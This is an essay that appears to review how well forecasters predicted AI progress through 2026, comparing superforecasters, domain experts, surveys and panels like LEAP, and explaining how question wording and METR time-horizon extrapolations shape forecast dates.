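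Errors also cancelled out in a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked at where each true value fell within the crowd's forecast distribution. If the crowd is unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly across the percentiles, and over all the questions together they were. But the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

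Prieto doubts that the overestimates have much to do with AI. One measure of computing power was the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on when conferences are held. The Metaculus crowd also wasn't very accurate. Its average log score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. When the crowd was too optimistic, the true value fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. If the crowd were calibrated, values would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

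### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most of the Metaculus questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon afterwards. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested forecasts about the years that followed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and the rest were specialists in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

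One question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Both scoring rules punish both groups heavily:

| Forecaster | Probability given | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
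| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| Someone who says 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |

The two groups look almost equally bad by the Brier score. The log score separates them more clearly because the difference depends on the ratio of their probabilities, and 8.6% is 3.7 times 2.3%. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts more on AI, by 3.7 to 1.

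The superforecasters were also further off than the experts on three benchmarks. They gave the score that AI reached on MATH (competition problems) a probability of 9.3%, while the experts gave it 21.4%. The figures were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), and 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY (reading comprehension). Across all four outcomes, the superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that treats the outcomes as independent. All four depended on the same improvement in language models, so the fair figure is probably much closer to 3 to 1.

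Forecasters with newer information came much closer on the olympiad. On Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), the crowd's median was December 2025. It gave a 25% chance of this happening before the end of June 2025 and a 25% chance of it happening after September 2026. Only 21 people made forecasts, and the question covered only publicly available models, but two more years of progress had clearly made the result much easier to foresee. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got full marks in July 2026.

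The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters did, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. This may be because specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the medians were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. The experts' better AI forecasts may therefore owe as much to a general optimism about their own subjects as to knowledge of AI.

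Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. On the AI benchmarks, however, assuming no change would have produced very large errors. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a single participant's forecast. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

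Participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with the probabilities they gave to catastrophes by 2100. The organisers had hoped this accuracy would help to show whose views on long-run dangers deserve trust, but so far it has not.

### A survey of people who expected AGI soon

A group that was already convinced of fast progress might have been expected to overshoot. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered an online survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025, as Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe. The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results:

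| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard problems with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
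| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents did well on the benchmarks, though the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. That already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. By Epoch AI's estimate, the early answers were about 30 points too low and the later ones about 10 points too high. These errors partly offset each other in the combined median of 40%.

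Some respondents' explanations of their answers help account for the 20-point miss on Cybench. Many thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test because doing so would invite scrutiny. Others called the benchmark hard without working out what its past trend implied. For SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were competing to do well and that scores usually climb fast once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds those arguments sound and is puzzled that the score stopped at 81%.

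Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. The companies' actual revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seemed to expect it to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8 times. The respondents were unusually bullish about AI's abilities, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

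Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, close to the ideal 80% and far better than the finance executives' 36%. On revenue, only 58% did. Because many people were guessing the same few numbers, these percentages are weaker evidence of calibration than 80% coverage over a hundred separate questions would be.

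Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but the gap could easily be chance. As in the XPT, short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run view to believe. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI calls this a crucial disagreement between Lifland and Erdil.

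### LEAP and the forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as the sort of people policymakers would be most likely to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Most of their forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, but outcomes have already surpassed a few of them.

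In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader objected that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so the advance was smaller than the scores suggested. With so few problems, a score of 33% is consistent with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%, which makes the benchmark a poor measure of ability. But even 15% would have been a year ahead of the experts' forecast.

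The panel's forecast of time horizon became outdated just as quickly. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while people were still answering, the evaluation organisation METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That was above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' forecast implied that the record would double about every seven months, but it had doubled in under three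 weeks. A single model release can produce a jump like that by chance, so this jump alone doesn't establish a new trend.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, admits to a similar mistake on FrontierMath in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He joined the panel as a forecaster in August 2025 and predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents, mostly junior people recruited online, had expected 40% by the end of 2025, so they were much closer than the panel of eminent experts, who answered months later.

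Todd compares several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026 and judges that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and someone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. Of Todd's own five formal forecasts, three had intervals that still looked right, and the other two greatly underestimated progress.

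The ranking of company leaders is the weakest part of the comparison because they did not answer LEAP's questions. Todd has to compare their interviews and essays with other people's numerical forecasts, and choose which statements to count. Musk's dates for superhuman AI would not pass even with the extra year. The gap between superforecasters and experts has better support, because both groups answered the same questions in the XPT and gave clearly different answers. That gap may be closing. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and experts by 2030.

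Todd gives two reasons for having been too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new one continued. The other mistake was about how scores grow. If progress doubles a low score in a given period, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, and someone who sees the first and expects another two points will be far too low. (Doubling has to stop well before 100%, so this helps only in the lower part of the range.)

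### Mathematics, where almost everyone was wrong

The largest errors were in mathematics. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2016 gave AI even odds of winning the Putnam, a hard contest for undergraduates, within 35 years. Their median estimate for AI that could pose and prove theorems good enough for the top of the field was 50 years, with a 10% chance within ten years. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI could solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd.

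OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came less than two years after that survey. A forecaster with a median of thirty years who assumed a constant yearly chance would give about 4% to the first 21 months, and one who expected the chance to rise would give less.

In August and September 2025, after the olympiad golds, LEAP asked 277 experts the broader question of whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd's estimate for the end of 2027 was 7%. If the Navier–Stokes proof counts, the experts' 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.30, and Todd's 7% gets 0.86 and 2.66.

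Many panellists with low forecasts started from the human record of one problem solved in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of anyone solving another would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' medians for 2027 and 2030 are almost the same as these figures, so however the experts arrived at them, their forecasts allowed for little speed-up of mathematics by AI before 2030.

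Panellists with low forecasts also argued that contest problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Some thought language models could never have the deep ideas required and that AI would need an entirely new architecture. These arguments were reasonable, and in June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had thought AI was very far from producing anything serious on the problems. Panellists with high forecasts often relied instead on the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had suggested in January 2025 that a solution to a Millennium problem, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes, was 12 to 18 months away. The solution came after about 20 months, from a different company, so in this case the chief executive's forecast was a better guide than the field's own authorities.

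A few of the panellists who gave low numbers may have been forecasting when the prize would be awarded rather than what AI could do. The prize rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and receiving the award, and many panellists thought this made 2027 almost impossible whatever AI could do. The September proof is little evidence against a 5% forecast made for that reason.

Todd reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of open problems less famous than Navier–Stokes. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed and another of the seven Millennium problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics,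 Brune and van Erven (2026) expect people to remember 2026 as the year mathematics changed, and think the main bottleneck is no longer finding proofs.

The 2016 question about posing and proving top theorems is harder to settle, because people chose most of the famous problems that AI has solved. The researchers gave AI a 10% chance of meeting that standard by the end of 2026. If AI does, that would be an ordinary surprise for a calibrated forecaster and a much smaller error than the 2024 survey's, even though the forecast was made eight years earlier.

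### Was everyone too slow?

Some forecasts, including the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months in reality. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. Most of the public predictions about 2025 collected in *2025 in AI predictions* were also too optimistic.

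*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the self-selection of optimistic researchers among the biases of expert surveys. This bias may have affected surveys after 2022 too. If so, something stronger outweighed it, because experts still predicted slower progress on benchmarks than occurred.

The evidence that forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress comes from a few dozen questions at most, and nearly all the clear cases concern language models between 2022 and 2026. One unexpectedly fast trend could have produced most of the errors. The 2016 survey covers a longer period and a wider range of tasks, including robotics, and its errors in the two directions balanced. Moving all its forecasts earlier by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29. Nobody can tell from the past four years alone whether the same correction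 would make forecasts for the next four more or less accurate.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how forecasters do. People who write forecasting questions tend to pick tests on which models have begun to improve but still have a long way to go, because a test that no model can start or every model has finished makes a dull question. Rapid gains are most likely on the tests they pick, and the best score on a fixed test can't fall. A panel that had to forecast housework by robots, or the share of Americans whose biggest worry is technology, would have had more chances to overestimate.

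Checking forecasts before their deadline tilts the results further, because an October review of year-end forecasts will catch more of those that were too low than of those that were too high. If the panel expects a score of 32% by the end of December and a model reaches 40% in June, the forecast is already known to be too low. If the score is still 20% in June, the forecast may yet come true, so it isn't counted as an error. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July, so that forecast already counts as a miss. Todd's own median for the leading companies was $225 billion, which may well prove too high but could not count as a miss in October.

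## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Two people who forecast AGI may be thinking of quite different events, whereas two people who forecast a benchmark score have the same test in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people can mean by an AI timeline, including the time until a system has particular abilities, until AI takes over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead.

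### Three milestones and their dates

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about AGI in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and it counts as having arrived when more than half the panellists agree that it exists.

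The Automated Coder is much narrower, since it concerns only software engineering at a leading AI company. The Metaculus crowd forecasts a third milestone in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges ask it hard questions to find out whether it is human. According to Longterm Wiki, the other criteria cover robotics, the MMLU exam questions and a set of programming problems called APPS.

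| | LEAP's AGI | Automated Coder | Metaculus' general AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Coding at a leading AI company | Conversation, exams, programming, robotics |
| Cost limit | Five times human labour | None stated | None stated |
| Who decides | A majority of LEAP panellists | Nobody named | Metaculus, from published criteria |
| Forecast | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | 15 April 2030 |
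| Date of forecast | April–May 2026 | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |

The three Automated Coder dates are forecasts by Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Lifland, respectively, from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They are probably out of date, because in November the same group forecast that a more demanding milestone would arrive in 2027.

Someone could accept every date in the table without contradiction. An AI that can replace software engineers may still be a poor lawyer, and Longterm Wiki warns that a system could pass the Metaculus tests without being able to replace workers. Traders in a very small Manifold betting market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the system that passes won't seem general enough to call AGI. The Metaculus milestone is harder than LEAP's in one respect, because it includes a robotics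 test and LEAP's leaves out physical work.

Wording doesn't explain the whole gap between 2030 and 2050, because the forecasters were different people and LEAP's panel answered seven months earlier. Two questions on Metaculus give a cleaner comparison. In late July 2026, its crowd expected the first "general" AI system in November 2030 and the first "weakly general" one in September 2027. A newspaper could report either date as the crowd's forecast for AGI. About 1,900 people had answered one question and 1,800 the other. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the weaker milestone requires tasks such as solving the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

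The Forecasting Research Institute's article contains two definitions. The main text sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote describes AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A reader who relies on the footnote will think the 2050 date refers to a considerably more capable system than it does.

### Every task or every occupation

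AI Impacts has tested the effect of wording by giving random groups of researchers different versions of a question. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The instructions for both versions were to consider what is feasible, not what employers adopt.

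An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that it was 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had found the same pattern:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
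|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 figure for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives it as 122 years away.

The wording also changes how much researchers seem to have revised their views. Their forecast dates for the question about tasks barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023. Over the same periods, their dates for the question about occupations moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier.

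Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the 69-year gap, but they suggest several possibilities. People who got the occupations version first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. Only the tasks version included an assumption that science would continue without major disruption, though that could explain so large a gap only if respondents thought such disruption very likely.

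The 2023 survey also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would be until the chance of the event reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Someone with consistent beliefs should describe the same curve either way, but for machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second, or roughly 2040 against 2057. The headline date of 2047 comes from giving the two groups equal weight.

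That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the headline date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The earlier surveys had also produced later dates when researchers gave probabilities for fixed years. Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate answers, but forecasters can answer both and check whether the results agree. For example, a 50% chance by 2040 is inconsistent with a 30% chance by 2043, because the probability can't be lower by a later date.

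Other surveys have changed the definition itself. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey whose definition required machines to outperform the median paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That standard is easier to meet than AI Impacts' requirement of every task or LEAP's comparison with the 90th percentile. Dates from the three surveys aren't directly comparable, though people often put them on one chart.

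### A median for something that may never happen

LEAP's experts did not say that AGI is as likely as not by 2050. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. The 2050 date is a conditional median, which assumes that this happens. Multiplying the two gives the chance that AGI arrives by 2050:

80% × 50% = 40%

The experts' other conditional figures were a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These fall to 20% and 60% once the 20% chance of no AGI this century is included. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the experts' conditional figures of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies a chance of about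 40% by 2047.

These results are approximate because 80% and 2050 are medians taken separately, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose there are three panellists:

| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panellist | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Second panellist | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Third panellist | 95% | 90% | 86% |
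| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **25%** |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the panel's median probability of AGI by 2050 is 25%. Multiplying medians can also give too low a figure. The exact median comes from multiplying each panellist's own figures and then taking the median of the results.

AI Impacts handles the possibility of "never" differently. It fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers, and that curve always reaches 100% eventually. A researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will never do every task therefore has no way to express it. For this reason, the AI Impacts date of 2047 and LEAP's 2050 would not be directly comparable even if their definitions matched.

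### Conditions that nobody stated

The institute stated the condition attached to LEAP's 2050 date, though it is easy to overlook. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, didn't make clear for years whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its supplementary documents implied that they did, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in August 2026 that the forecasters had not thought much about it and that some had explicitly assumed no such slowdown. They decided only then to forecast the fastest feasible progress rather than what would actually happen.

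Differences in wording matter more as the forecast dates get closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They place this milestone at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though in the same article they urge the industry to pause.

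Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody slows AI development, and gives the milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. The unconditional chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. The same person can therefore answer "probably" when asked about 2027 assuming no slowdown, and "probably not" when asked without that assumption. A government deciding whether to slow AI needs the 60% figure, because it wants to know what happens if it does nothing, while a company planning its hiring for 2028 needs the 45% figure.

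These differences do not explain all of the disagreement. In November Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, again assuming no slowdown. LEAP defines AGI similarly, but its experts' answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP's AGI must also be on sale, meet a cost limit and convince a majority of the panel, and its panellists had to allow for regulation. They also answered before the evidence that led the AI Futures group to change its forecasts in November. But these further differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than a decade, so the two groups probably do disagree about how fast AI will improve.

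### When a vote share looks like a probability

LEAP's first report, published in 2025, misstated its panellists' forecasts. According to the report, the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the actual question, which was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of progress. The experts had predicted shares of a vote, which the report presented as probabilities.

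Two forecasters can predict the same share of votes for "rapid" progress while disagreeing about how likely it is. Suppose Ana gives rapid progress a 30% chance. She expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 3% to choose it if it doesn't, so her expected share is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 3%, or about 23%. Ben is certain that progress will be moderate, but he also answers 23% because he expects that share of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote is not giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning.

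The report had also left out the words "best matching", which made it sound as though experts had forecast that everything in a scenario would come true. After readers pointed out both problems, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Asking about a panel's future verdict is useful because it gives a vague event a definite result and lets the organisers reward accurate forecasts. LEAP's later AGI question also uses a panel verdict, but forecasters give the probability that more than half the panel will agree, so the 80% is a probability, unlike the 23%.

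### A question that someone can settle

A usable forecasting question specifies the event, the date, who will judge it, what source they will use and what happens in edge cases. Many famous claims about AI don't specify the event clearly enough. Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was too vague to check until Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, clarified it in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Under Redwood's definition, AI must be able to do nearly all the remote work of any given company in most fields, though there need not be enough computing power to do this for every company at once. Redwood gave the clarified event a chance of about 6%.

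The Automated Coder has a clear enough event but no judge or source to settle whether it has happened. No company is likely to have to choose between all its engineers and all its AI, so outsiders would have to guess which it would keep. LEAP's AGI question does have a judge, its panel, but the question runs to 2100 and the institute plans to run the panel only through 2028, so someone will have to decide who votes after that.

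A forecast can depend more on how a question treats edge cases than on its headline. One Astral Codex Ten reader gave estimates from 80% to 5% for an AI-created song reaching the top 20, depending on what counted as AI-created. The song might have a human composer and an AI singer, lyrics that AI drafted and people rewrote, or a few AI-generated loops in the backing track.

"AI will replace programmers by 2030" could be reworded as "Will the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for employed software developers in May 2030 be less than half its figure for May 2025?" The bureau is the source, and a named person can act as judge. The question's writer still has to decide what happens if the bureau redefines the occupation or stops publishing the figure, and whether a fall caused by a recession counts. Because the new question is about employment, it could resolve "no" even if AI can do all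 the work.

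## Turning a measured trend into a date

To get a date for an AI milestone, a forecaster can choose something measurable, such as the length of coding task that models can finish, and find how fast it has been growing. The forecaster then decides what level counts as the milestone and works out when the measure will reach it if the growth continues. Individual participants in the XPT failed to beat this kind of simple extrapolation, so it is a sensible place to start. But each step involves a choice, and some choices can move the date by years.

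### How METR measures time horizon

Forecasters extend METR's time horizon more often than any other AI trend. Transformer's critique, *Against the METR graph*, quotes the AI Futures Project calling the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), describes how METR produced the version of the chart that ended in May 2026. METR wrote 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. It timed software engineers on the tasks, typically with about four attempts per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks without usable human times, it relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempted the tasks several times, but how long it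 took doesn't affect the measurement.

METR then fits a curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human and p is the model's chance of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). Suppose β is 0.6 and a model's 50% horizon is one hour. The curve then gives it a 35% chance on two-hour tasks and an 80% chance on twelve-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is twelve minutes.

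METR calculates each model's horizon without using its release date, then plots the horizons against release dates on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. The points fall roughly along a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian criticise several things about the chart but accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's latest update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours at 50% success on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with a record of about an hour in March 2025. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is a bit slower than METR's estimate, though METR also changed the tasks in between.

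### From hours to a date

If the measure keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait is

months to target = doubling time × log2(target ÷ present level)

A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and uses both METR's latest estimate of the doubling time and the 7-month doubling time it found for 2019 to 2025.

| Target, at 50% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
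|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 2.63 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18.4 months (June 2028) |
| Work-year | 6.21 | 22.4 months (October 2028) | 43.5 months (July 2030) |

Switching from the fast doubling time to the slow one delays the projected date for the work-year by 21 months. Raising the target from a work-month to a work-year adds 13 months at the fast rate and 25 at the slow one. Today's horizon matters much less. If its true value were less than half of 27 hours, the work-year would arrive about four months later at the fast rate.

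An error of that size is possible. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reran METR's analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the human attempts that failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. The slope could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possibility that remains untested.

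### Extrapolating uplift instead

The AI Futures Project used to forecast the Automated Coder from time horizons. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x today, a gain that doubles every 5 months, and an uplift of 20x at the milestone:

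5 × log2((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 = 21 months

That leads to May 2028. Other values that Lifland and colleagues mention give quite different answers when they replace one input at a time:

| Input changed | New value | Basis for it | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Present uplift | 1.04x | Rough lower bound, from a METR study | 44 |
| Present uplift | 1.7x | A private estimate for all AI research labour | 24 |
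| Present uplift | 4x | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 13 |
| Doubling time | 2 months | Growth in Anthropic's surveys | 8 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | The same, adjusted for an unusually strong model | 15 |
| Uplift at the milestone | 32x | The group's full model | 25 |

The present level matters most in this method. Going from 1.04x to 2x takes more than four doublings, because the gain has to grow from 0.04 to 1. The required level, which was the main weakness of the time-horizon method, now changes the date by less than four months. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they exaggerate the gain by the same factor every time, the doubling time is still right even though the present level is wrong.

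The group also extrapolated AI company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue all led to nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement justifies only a little extra confidence, because the three measures are not independent and the group concedes that it may have subconsciously picked inputs that confirmed its views. The forecasters' final ranges were much wider than the agreement might suggest, with Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder running from January 2027 to April 2030 and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

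### Which stretch of the past to extend

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days so far in 2025. At these rates, going from today's 27 hours to a work-year would take 43, 38 or 28 months.

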